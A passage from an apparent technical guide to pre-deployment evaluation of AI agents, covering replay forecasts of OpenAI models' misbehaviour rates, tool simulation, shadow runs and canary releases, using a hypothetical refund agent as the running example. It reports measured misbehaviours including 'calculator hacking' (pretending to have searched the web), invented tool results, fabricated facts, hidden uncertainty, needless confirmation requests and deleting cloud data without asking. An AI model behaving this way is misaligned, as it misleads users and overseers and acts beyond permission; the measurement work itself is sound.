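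Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a factor, dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. OpenAI reports a median factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7.

The forecast and actual rates also have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. As with the pooled robot tasks, a method can do well on this measure just by reproducing which misbehaviours are common in every release and which are rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates allow a comparison with the simplest forecast, that rates will stay the same as GPT-5.2's. Replay's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

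| GPT-5.4, cases per 100,000 replies | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

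The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The rate tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, although the forecast was a fall to 1.7.

Before seeing the outcomes, the team had committed itself to a formal test of replay against the old rates. If a behaviour occurs K times in N replies and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's penalty is:

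penalty = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The penalty grows as the actual count becomes less likely under the forecast. Replay had a lower penalty than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two times in three (p = 0.66), so the test doesn't support the claim that replay predicts better.

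The average depends heavily on three behaviours. Replay's large gain on tool results almost exactly cancels its large loss on fabricated facts, and its loss on calculator hacking puts it behind overall. Fixing one fault in the replay, or introducing a new one, could therefore reverse the result.

OpenAI argues that the changes matter most for a release decision, and replay predicted those better than the old rate did. Replay had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. Judging replay by those 11 favours it, because the old rate is bound to be wrong by at least that factor for each of them, and nobody knows before the release which behaviours they will be. This objection matters less for the shop, because its agent would be taking over from people, so "the same as before" is a poor forecast to begin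 with.

The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts also makes them slightly weaker evidence. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The final analysis uses the April forecasts and favours replay over the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). But the team corrected an error in the rival method after seeing the outcomes, and Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

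### Replaying a model on its own traffic

A forecast can be wrong because GPT-5.4's users brought different requests from GPT-5.2's, or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions in which GPT-5.4 works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own and replayed GPT-5.4 on those. The model and the conversations then matched production, so apart from chance, any difference from the production rate had to come from the replay environment. The total error splits into two factors:

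forecast / actual rate = (forecast / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / actual rate)

The first factor is the case-mix error, because it compares the same model in the same environment on different conversations. The second is the environment error. Suppose the forecast for some misbehaviour is 4 per 100,000, the same-model replay gives 5, and the actual rate is 20 (all invented figures). The forecast is too low by a factor of 5, of which a factor of 1.25 (5/4) comes from the case mix and a factor of 4 (20/5) from the environment.

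The split can also show that a forecast was right by luck. If the forecast is 10, the same-model replay gives 5 and the actual rate is 10, two errors of a factor of 2 have cancelled out. The errors in the next forecast may not cancel out.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, since a web search repeated months later returns different pages.

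OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. That seems right for successive versions of ChatGPT, whose users change gradually. It is less certain for a new product, where the mix of cases may shift more than it did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single deployment than between one model and the next. This suggests replaying the most recent conversations available, though some of the variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during those months.

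A developer can also run the check on the outgoing model before releasing its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the results of replaying GPT-5.5 on its own ChatGPT traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the latter errors were too large to be due to chance.

To reduce the effect of such errors, OpenAI forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's changes by comparing its replay with the old model's replay. In a hypothetical example, the old model misbehaves 4 times per 100,000 in replay and the new one 6 times, so the forecast is a 50% increase, even if the old model's real rate is 8. This works if the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, but fails if, say, the new model uses the browser far more and the replay simulates the browser inaccurately.

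OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.5 itself before the release, in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). They never had a fair test, because OpenAI then changed its replay software so much that the later production figures were no longer comparable. A team that wants a track record for its forecasts has to keep the old version of its replay software and graders, even after it has built better ones.

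The refund shop's first agent has no past cases of its own to replay, but the shop could run a similar check with its staff. They would answer last spring's messages again, using the replay's copy of the order system, and the shop would compare their new decisions with the originals. Frequent differences would suggest that the replay is missing information or that staff decide inconsistently. Either problem would make the agent's results harder to interpret.

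### Simulating the tools

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each may change files that later calls read. If an unreleased model made those calls on live systems, it could cause the harm the test was meant to predict, so OpenAI simulates the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. In each task, GPT-5.5 took over from GPT-5.4 partway through.

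The tool simulator had the four aids mentioned earlier. When the candidate made the same call as the old model, the simulator could return the result recorded in the original run, including any network failure, though this helped less once the candidate took a different route. It could run many commands in an isolated copy of the old code, so their results were real. The stored tool calls showed what a tool's output normally looks like, and the read-only connections let it look up what a live call would probably have returned.

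For the shop, these would be the saved exchange, a dated copy of the order database, a file of old responses from the payment provider, and the courier's tracking page.

To test realism, GPT-5.4 was given the beginning of a task and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulator had all four. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

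The team had alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's for eight rounds, so the figure applies to a simulator tuned against that judge. It also covers only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, the simulated ending won 42 per cent of the time.

### Convincing runs and accurate forecasts

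A simulator can do well when a judge compares its runs with real ones, pair by pair, and still be bad at forecasting how often something happens. Suppose the courier's tracking page fails in 3 per cent of the shop's live cases, and the agent makes up a delivery date whenever that happens (invented figures). A simulator in which the page never fails will still produce plausible runs. A judge that knows about the failures can be certain which run is real in 3 per cent of the pairs and has to guess in the others, so it will mistake the simulated run for the real one 48.5 per cent of the time. That is close to the 50 per cent a perfect simulator would score, but a forecast based on this simulator would include no made-up dates.

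Forecasts are likely to go wrong on rare tool failures because, as Williams and colleagues note, unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave. A forecast could still be accurate even if a judge recognised the simulated runs, for example by an odd timestamp that has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

Comparing rates of misaligned behaviour gives better evidence. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks with the tool simulator, the rates were close to the real ones, "just about, within error bars". This shows that the simulated environment was roughly right for a model whose real behaviour OpenAI already knew.

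Compared with GPT-5.5, the new model GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions in replay that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company, so the simulator with the less convincing runs seems to have predicted this change well. It had an advantage, though, because some of the recorded tasks came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the mix of cases closer to the real one than a forecaster can usually expect.

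OpenAI now relies on such results when it describes new models. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol had.

### What replay leaves out

In all of these studies, a developer tested its own models on its own private data, so outsiders can't repeat them. Williams and colleagues did register their forecasts and publish the failed test, which makes the favourable results easier to believe.

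OpenAI also measured unwanted behaviour rather than task success. A model that refused every request would have very low rates of hate speech and fabricated facts, but it would complete no tasks. OpenAI says the method could in principle measure any property of a model in use, but it has shown accuracy only for misbehaviour. The shop needs to know how many refunds the agent gets right, and comparing the agent's decisions with the staff's will count the agent as wrong whenever it corrects a staff mistake.

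The same graders mark the forecast and the outcome. If a grader flags harmless replies, it will do so in both, so the forecast may look accurate even when both rates are wrong. Replay can also introduce grading errors. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was producing false reports of fabricated facts, perhaps more often for one model than the other.

Most of the chat results are based on a single reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. That may be true for ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates, but much of the refund agent's work comes after it has asked for the photograph, so testing a single reply would miss that work.

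Cutting off the conversation also removes the user's reaction, which can be the clearest sign of a mistake. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the model wrote one that deleted entire rows. The fault became apparent only when the user ran the macro and complained, so an audit of the reply alone could easily have missed it.

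The audit step has had one success, in hindsight. An audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would catch rarer kinds.

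OpenAI estimates that it can't measure problems that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The shop would be limited to measuring much more common mistakes. If it replayed 5,000 old requests, a mistake that the agent makes once in 10,000 requests would have about a 39 per cent chance of appearing (invented figures). Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the risky cases and correcting the rates afterwards, but this helps only with risks that somebody can identify in advance.

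Replaying recorded cases can't test uses that the records don't contain, however many cases are sampled. If staff have only answered messages in English but the agent will also accept Polish, the replay will include no Polish requests. Williams and colleagues likewise warn against treating their results as evidence about models that can suddenly do much more than their predecessors.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

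Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The better of two models could be identified from the WildChat replays 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

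*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between the WildChat rates and the real rates was 0.65, and 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. So if an outside evaluator finds a misbehaviour 10 times in 100,000 replies, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. That accuracy is enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check a developer's claim that it has halved a rate.

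WildChat predicted least well where current use differs most from the conversations it contains. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consist only of a greeting. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include those six, so the safer conclusion is that the errors were much larger, by an uncertain factor. An evaluator of the refund agent would be working in this area, where WildChat's predictions are less accurate.

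Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for replies that conceal the model's uncertainty roughly tripled. This is expected, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Companies can't share their users' data with each other, but public conversations allow comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an automated alignment test from Anthropic, the two rankings correlated at 0.973. Petri targets serious dangers such as deception, while WildChat is mostly ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll therefore consider whether both rankings mainly reflect common faults, such as overconfidence or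 poor judgement about what to refuse.

They could measure WildChat's errors only by comparing it with OpenAI's private records. The errors may be larger or smaller for another developer's models, partly because the conversations in WildChat were all originally with OpenAI's models. An outside evaluator would need that developer's help to find out.

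## Shadow execution: live inputs without live actions

Replay can only use requests that customers have already sent. Shadow execution lets the refund agent make mistakes on this morning's requests without costing anyone money, because staff still handle every case, but the shop never sees what those mistakes would have led to. (All figures about the shop in this section are invented.)

### One message, two decisions

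At 10.02 a customer writes about a cracked kettle. The message system puts her message in the staff queue and sends a copy to the agent's harness. By the time a member of staff opens the case at 11.30, the courier has added a note that its driver dropped the parcel. If the agent had decided at 10.02, it would not have seen that note, and its decision might have differed from the staff member's for reasons unrelated to judgement. The harness therefore waits until the staff member opens the case, then gives the agent the same message, order record and tracking data, and saves a copy of all three.

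Starting the agent too late also spoils the comparison. If it reads the order after the staff member has issued the refund, it will correctly refuse to pay again, and the log will record a disagreement. It can also copy the staff member's answer if it has access to their notes.

The safest way to keep the agent's actions from taking effect is to give its account read-only access and have the harness intercept every call outside a short list of permitted look-ups. A list of forbidden calls is riskier because a new tool will be live until somebody adds it to the list. When the agent calls the payment tool, the harness records the amount, the recipient and the time, but it also has to send the agent a reply. If the reply reports a successful payment, everything the agent does next is based on a payment that never happened.

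The team compares actions, so two replies that both ask for a photograph count as agreement even if they are worded differently. When the actions differ, for example because the agent would have paid at once and the staff member asked for a photograph, someone who did not handle the case decides which was right. That person sees the case as it stood at 11.30 and the two proposals in random order, without knowing which is the agent's. The team reduces each proposal to an action, an amount and a short reason, because a polished paragraph would reveal which one is the agent's.

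### How scores change on live data

Hospitals call this kind of test a silent trial. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system of language model agents that searches doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They first scored it on 263 old notes, then ran it silently on 884 new ones over three months in 2025.

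The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's findings that are real with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. On the old notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. In the silent trial, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

The scores don't measure quite the same thing, because the silent-trial figures also cover whether the doctor blamed the drug and how certain the doctor was. But the system had scored above 0.9 on those questions too when it read the old notes, so the extra questions probably explain little of the fall. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to a broader range of patients, new record templates and different writing habits, though they did not measure these separately.

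*The silent trial* reports a larger drop. It uses AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. A model that scored 0.90 on old data scored 0.50 on live data, but no patient received worse care as a result. After its developers dealt with changes in the data and added clinically relevant information, the model scored 0.85 on data from the first silent trial and 0.91 on data from a second. The score from the second trial is better evidence, because a team that repairs a model after studying its failures may fit it to those failures.

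Some live faults cannot appear in a replay. *DEPLOYR* describes 12 silently deployed models that predicted laboratory results. Their AUROC was generally several percentage points lower than on old records. One possible cause was that some data fields existed in the hospital's data warehouse but were not accessible when the models ran. The shop could have the same problem if the courier enters delivery dates overnight. In every case, a replay built from the archive would then give the agent a date it would not have had at the time.

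Running a system on live inputs also shows the current mix of cases. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports that 10.1 per cent of 375 X-ray examinations in its silent trial preceded a deterioration, compared with 20.3 per cent in its older test data. A drop like this affects how far staff can trust an alarm, even if the model is as good as before. Suppose a fraud alarm catches 80 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones. If a fifth of claims are false, 67 per cent of its alarms are correct, but that falls to 47 per cent if only a tenth are false.

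*Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke University's health innovation institute puts a silent stage between tests on old records and clinical use. Many research projects never reach that stage. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* notes that most articles in its collection did not address shadow testing or prospective trials. The teams that publish silent trials may therefore be unusually careful, and the performance drops they report may not be typical in size.

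### Leaks, costs and customers' data

Blocking writes doesn't stop every side effect, because the agent's reads can also slow down a shared database or change the systems it reads from. A fraud-scoring company might count each look-up as another refund attempt and raise the customer's risk score. A link to a photograph might work only once, so the staff member can't open it after the agent has. The shop can look for these side effects by running the agent on a made-up customer and checking every connected system for changes.

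Information can also leak to the staff, who may follow the agent's proposal if they can see it. The shop would then no longer be comparing two independent decisions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run on 1,052 admissions in which the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them, partly to avoid influencing their decisions.

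The shop pays for every request twice, once for the staff member's work and once for the agent's, but judging the results may cost more than running the agent. At 10 cents a request, running the agent on 10,000 requests costs 1,000 euros. If people judge 850 of those cases at six minutes each, they need 85 hours. In Gallifant and colleagues' silent trial, the computing cost about two US cents a note, or $18.50 in total. In a separate experiment, unaided staff took a median of about seven minutes to review a note. At that speed, one person would need roughly 105 hours to review all 884 notes in the trial.

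A shadow run also uses the data of customers who get nothing from it. Their names, addresses and photographs may go to the company that runs the model, and the logs are another copy the shop must protect. Hospital review boards let Gallifant and colleagues use patients' notes without individual consent because the research carried minimal risk and did not change anyone's care. But a shadow run can expose private data even if it leaves the service unchanged. The shop should remove details the agent does not need, limit who can read the logs and set a date for deleting them.

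### When the agent and the staff agree

Predictions are easier to score in shadow execution than decisions. A child's hospital stay ends on a particular day whatever a model predicted, so the hospital can eventually check the prediction. But if the agent proposes declining a refund and a staff member issues it, the shop never learns whether the customer would have disputed the charge with her bank if the refund had been declined. In most cases, the shop can only compare the agent's decisions with the staff's.

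Suppose that after 10,000 requests the log looks like this:

| Invented example | Staff pay | Staff decline | Staff refer to fraud team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes to pay | 7,900 | 150 | 70 |
| Agent proposes to decline | 80 | 1,730 | 10 |
| Agent proposes to refer | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 8,000 | 1,900 | 100 |

The agent and the staff agree on 9,650 requests, or 96.5 per cent. But of the 100 requests that staff sent to the fraud team, the agent would have sent only 20 and paid 70. If those 70 claims average 400 euros, and the staff were right to suspect them, the agent would have paid out 28,000 euros. These disagreements barely lower the overall agreement rate because suspected fraud makes up only 1 per cent of requests.

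High agreement is also easy to achieve when most cases have the same answer. An agent that paid everybody would agree with the staff 80 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, compares the agreement rate with the rate expected if the agent and the staff made each type of decision as often as they do now but independently of each other:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

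Here the expected agreement is about 68.4 per cent and kappa is about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is still high, so correcting for chance doesn't reveal the fraud problem either. The team has to read the table column by column and assign a cost to each kind of mistake.

The table also doesn't show who was right. Suppose blind judges examine all 350 disagreements and find the staff right in 210, the agent right in 120 and neither right in 20. The staff's accuracy is then 0.9 percentage points higher than the agent's, because (210 − 120) / 10,000 = 0.009. Cases where both were right or both were wrong don't affect the difference, so the shop can compare the agent with its staff by judging only the disagreements.

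To find out how often the agent is right, the shop also has to check some of the cases where the agent and the staff agreed. If judges check 500 of these at random and find 10 wrong, about 2 per cent of the 9,650 agreements are shared mistakes. The agent would then be right about 95.8 per cent of the time and the staff about 96.7 per cent. Shared mistakes are especially likely if developers tuned the agent on the staff's past decisions, because it may have learned the staff's errors.

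A separate experiment by Gallifant and colleagues shows that agreement between reviewers can rise much more than their accuracy. Seventeen research staff reviewed notes with and without the system's suggestions. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the severity of current side effects, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. But the reviewers graded all six side effects correctly in only 25.9 per cent of cases with the suggestions, compared with 19.4 per cent without them.

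The researchers think the reviewers probably anchored on the suggestions, but could not tell how much of the new consistency came from uncritical acceptance. The shop's judges could also anchor on the two proposals, so they should write down their own decision before looking at either.

Because the unaided reviewers had low accuracy, a test that treated any one reviewer's answers as correct would often have marked the system's correct answers wrong. Similarly, a refund agent that was much better than the shop's staff would have to disagree with them often.

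### After the first different step

So far the comparison has treated a request as a single decision, but a difficult refund can take 20 steps, including look-ups, questions, checks and messages. A shadow run is open-loop, so what happens after each step depends on the staff member's action, not the agent's.

Suppose the agent takes the same action as the staff member 98 per cent of the time at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that it stays on the staff member's path for the whole task is:

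0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

In about a third of such tasks, the agent would have taken at least one different step. A different step isn't necessarily a mistake, since the agent might check the tracking page before the order record and reach the same result.

The assumption that steps are independent matters a great deal. Suppose the agent matches the staff at every step in nine tasks out of ten, but at only 80 per cent of steps in the tenth because it involves an unusual return. The average is still 98 per cent per step, but the agent matches the staff throughout about 90 per cent of tasks. With the same average, the share of tasks without a difference could be as low as 60 per cent, if no task contains more than one difference, or as high as 98 per cent, if all the differences fall in a few tasks. The team should therefore use the log to count the tasks without a difference.

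When the agent diverges from the staff member, the team can put it back on the staff member's path or simulate what would have happened next. Suppose the agent asks for the kettle's serial number and the staff member asks for a photograph. To put the agent back on the staff member's path, the team records the difference, then shows the agent the staff member's question and the customer's real reply with the photograph. Every later input is real, and the team can test the agent's judgement of the photograph. But the agent never has to deal with a customer who can't find a serial number. It also continues from a conversation it would not have produced, which may make its later decisions worse or better than they would be in production.

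If the team simulates the rest of the conversation, a simulated customer and simulated tools take over at the point of divergence. The agent then faces the consequences of its question and has a chance to recover from it. But from then on the test is a sandbox that started from live data, and it has the faults of simulated customers, who may, for example, be far too patient when asked for a serial number. The longer the simulation runs, the less of the result comes from live data.

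A team can use resetting to test single decisions, such as whether the agent recognises a doctored photograph, and simulation to test recovery. It can do both from the same log, provided it reports the results separately. To see how real customers respond to the agent's own choices, the shop has to let the agent act, as in a canary deployment.

### Open-loop driving tests

Research on self-driving cars offers the most evidence on how badly open-loop scores can mislead. In an open-loop test, a model sees recordings of a human or expert driver and proposes actions, but its proposals don't affect what the recorded car does. The recordings are usually old, so these tests are closer to replay than to a live shadow run.

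Codevilla, López and colleagues trained many driving models in the CARLA simulator for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018). They measured how much each model's steering differed from the expert's on recordings, then let the models drive in the simulator. Steering error correlated only weakly with driving performance, and two models with the same average error could drive very differently.

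One reason is that an average doesn't show how errors add up. Suppose a car travelling at 35 km/h is always heading one degree off course. If the error alternates between left and right every second, the car stays within about 17 centimetres of its path. If the error is always to the left, the car is 1.7 metres off after ten seconds and may be in the next lane. The average size of the error is one degree in both cases. Similarly, if a refund agent asks one unnecessary question every time the customer replies, it could look nearly perfect at each step, but the customer may give up.

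Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, used longer routes, more towns and more measures of driving than earlier studies, and found even weaker correlations. They improved the correlation by more than 13 per cent by giving extra weight to errors in situations where the model's uncertainty was high. They measured uncertainty by running the model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off and checking how much its outputs varied. The shop could similarly run the agent several times on each live request and send the cases where its proposals differ to the judges first.

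Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores for the same driving methods in open-loop and closed-loop tests. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the expert's path and closed-loop driving score, but the seven pairs of scores in their table give about −0.14. A useful measure would give a strongly negative correlation, since smaller distances should go with better driving. Seven methods are too few to rule out a relationship, but neither figure supports relying on this measure.

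NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, uses an open-loop score that predicts closed-loop driving much better. It checks whether a planned four-second path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight methods, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, though with so few methods the true correlation could plausibly be as low as about 0.5. The result still suggests that the shop should score the agent's proposals on their likely cost and whether they follow its refund rules, as well as on how often they match the staff's decisions.

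The rankings differed most for a method called SafeDrive, which had the best collision score and came third in NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower closed-loop rank to overcautious driving, which incurs penalties for slowness. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the version of the closed-loop test used for these scores counts slow driving separately.

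The other cars in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 training checkpoints from each of two versions of one driving model. Checkpoints with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests, possibly because the recorded traffic could not react. A developer who used those scores to choose a checkpoint would probably have chosen a bad one.

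However, Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo, the self-driving company, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular way as developers enlarge models of a single design. This relationship did not hold across different designs. Shadow scores may therefore be more useful for comparing successive versions of the refund agent than for comparing agents from different suppliers. Even then, the *iPad* result shows that the comparison can mislead if the team picks the wrong score.

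*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends combining at least one measure from real recordings with one test in which the surroundings react. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary because they cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the system can recover.

The exact correlations won't carry over to refunds. Most of the closed-loop tests were simulations, and a car makes many more decisions in a minute than a refund agent does in a conversation. A customer can also correct an agent that has the wrong order. The reason for the gap does carry over, because in both cases the system's actions should have changed what it saw next but didn't.

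### Shadow runs on a simulated robot

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tried to measure what a shadow stage adds to a sandbox. They studied a robot arm whose skills come as separate software modules. Before a new version of a skill can replace the old one, it must pass checks on its interface and permissions, then a sandbox test, then a shadow run. In the shadow run, both versions receive the same inputs, but only the old one controls the arm. Monitoring continues after the replacement, and the system can return to the old version.

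For each of three skills (grasping, aligning and placing an object), the researchers prepared six harmless new versions and eight with deliberate faults. Some of the faulty versions expected different inputs or requested wider permissions. Others behaved worse or were harder to recover from when they failed.

The sandbox made 60 per cent of the detections and the shadow runs made the rest. In an average run of the experiment, the sandbox found 24 cases of behaviour drifting towards or beyond the policy limits, 18 stalls and 6 cases of weakened recovery. The shadow runs added 17 cases of policy drift, some further stalls and 8 cases of unstable retrying. The sandbox found no unstable retrying, which appeared only with the timing of the live input stream.

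Unstable retrying is the clearest evidence that the shadow stage found something the sandbox did not. The extra policy drift is harder to interpret, because the sandbox could detect it too, and more sandbox testing might have found some of the same cases. The experiment had only 24 faulty versions, so the detections seem to be incidents, several of which could come from one version. The 40 per cent should not be read as the share of faulty upgrades that only a shadow run would catch.

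Qin and colleagues also compared the whole process with simpler ways of handling upgrades, over six rounds and 15 repetitions:

| Way of handling upgrades | Task success in the final round | Unsafe activations in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old versions | 65.5% | 0% |
| Install every new version at once | 72.9% | 60% |
| Use the staged process | 67.4% | 0% |

The staged process prevented the unsafe activations, but it kept only about 2 of the 7 points of improvement that immediate upgrades brought. The difference in success between staged and immediate upgrades could be due to chance (p = 0.094).

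Removing only the shadow stage raised unsafe activations from zero to 6.2 per cent and hardly changed task success. The researchers calculated this figure from records of the complete process, estimating what would have happened without that stage, rather than running a full new experiment. They report that repeating the test on five runs gave similar figures, but elsewhere in the paper they list independent repeats of the same test as future work.

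The entire study ran in PyBullet, a physics simulator, so the "live" inputs were simulated too. A physical robot would add worn parts, communication delays and people nearby. Two versions can't control one arm at the same time, so the design runs the shadow version in a parallel simulator. The study therefore compares two stages of testing inside a simulation and does not measure transfer to production.

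## Canary deployment: limited live action against a control group

Customers in a shadow run only ever deal with the staff. In a canary deployment the refund agent acts, and the shop accepts a limited number of real mistakes in order to see what follows from its decisions. (All figures about the shop in this section are invented.)

### Setting up the two groups

Suppose the shop receives 50,000 requests a day. It sends a random 2 per cent, or 1,000 requests, to the agent as canary tasks. It also picks 1,000 of the requests handled by staff at random as the control group and checks the outcomes of both groups in the same way.

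The two groups have to run at the same time. Google warns against replacing the old system and comparing results before and after, because time is one of the biggest causes of change in any measurement. A Monday release would compare weekday users with weekend users. If the shop's agent took over every request on 2 January, it would have to handle the returns of unwanted Christmas presents and would look worse than the staff did in December.

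Groups that run at the same time can still differ in ways unrelated to the change. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the open-source release tool Spinnaker, advises against comparing new canary servers with production servers that have been running for weeks. It recommends starting an equal number of fresh servers with the old version at the same time as the canary. Likewise, the shop's agent and control staff should work from the same queue under the same refund rules.

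The agent will pass some requests to a person. If it hands over its 150 hardest cases each day and the team counts them as staff cases, the agent's results improve and the staff's get worse, even though the quality of the work hasn't changed. The team should therefore count every request in the group it was first assigned to, and count the time staff spend on handed-over requests against the agent.

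The canary's results also need separate monitoring. In Google's example, a canary that receives 5 per cent of traffic and fails on 20 per cent of it raises the overall error rate by only 1 percentage point, which can look like ordinary noise. With a 2 per cent share, the refund agent could get half its requests wrong and raise the shop's overall error rate by the same amount.

Before the canary starts, the team writes down how long it will last, which harms count and what result will end it early. If the agent passes, the team gives it a larger share of requests, and if it fails, staff take the requests back. Google recommends doing this in several stages, starting with a small one that relies on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and moving to stages large enough for subtler measures. It also strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping changes can contaminate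 each other's results.

### Why the question is whether the canary is worse

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's system for evaluating canaries, which handles hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. The system checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control group, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. It compares measures such as the crash rate in the two groups and returns a pass or a fail. A single failed check fails the canary.

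Comparing the agent with a control group is easier than judging its health in isolation, because outside events affect both groups. If the payment provider is slow one afternoon, the agent's cases take longer, but so do the staff's cases. To judge the agent's speed without a control group, the team would have to know how long a refund should take that afternoon.

Comparing the canary with a control group can miss a fault that harms both. Like a shadow run, a faulty canary can slow down a database that both groups share, which shrinks the difference between them. Google therefore recommends absolute limits as well. The shop needs one anyway, because it wants an agent that settles at least 85 per cent of requests, and an agent that only matched the staff in a bad month might not.

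A pass also doesn't show that the groups are equal. Suppose that after one day the agent has made 12 mistakes in 1,000 tasks and the staff have made 10. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.7 to 1.1 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the agent's true error rate could still be twice that of the staff.

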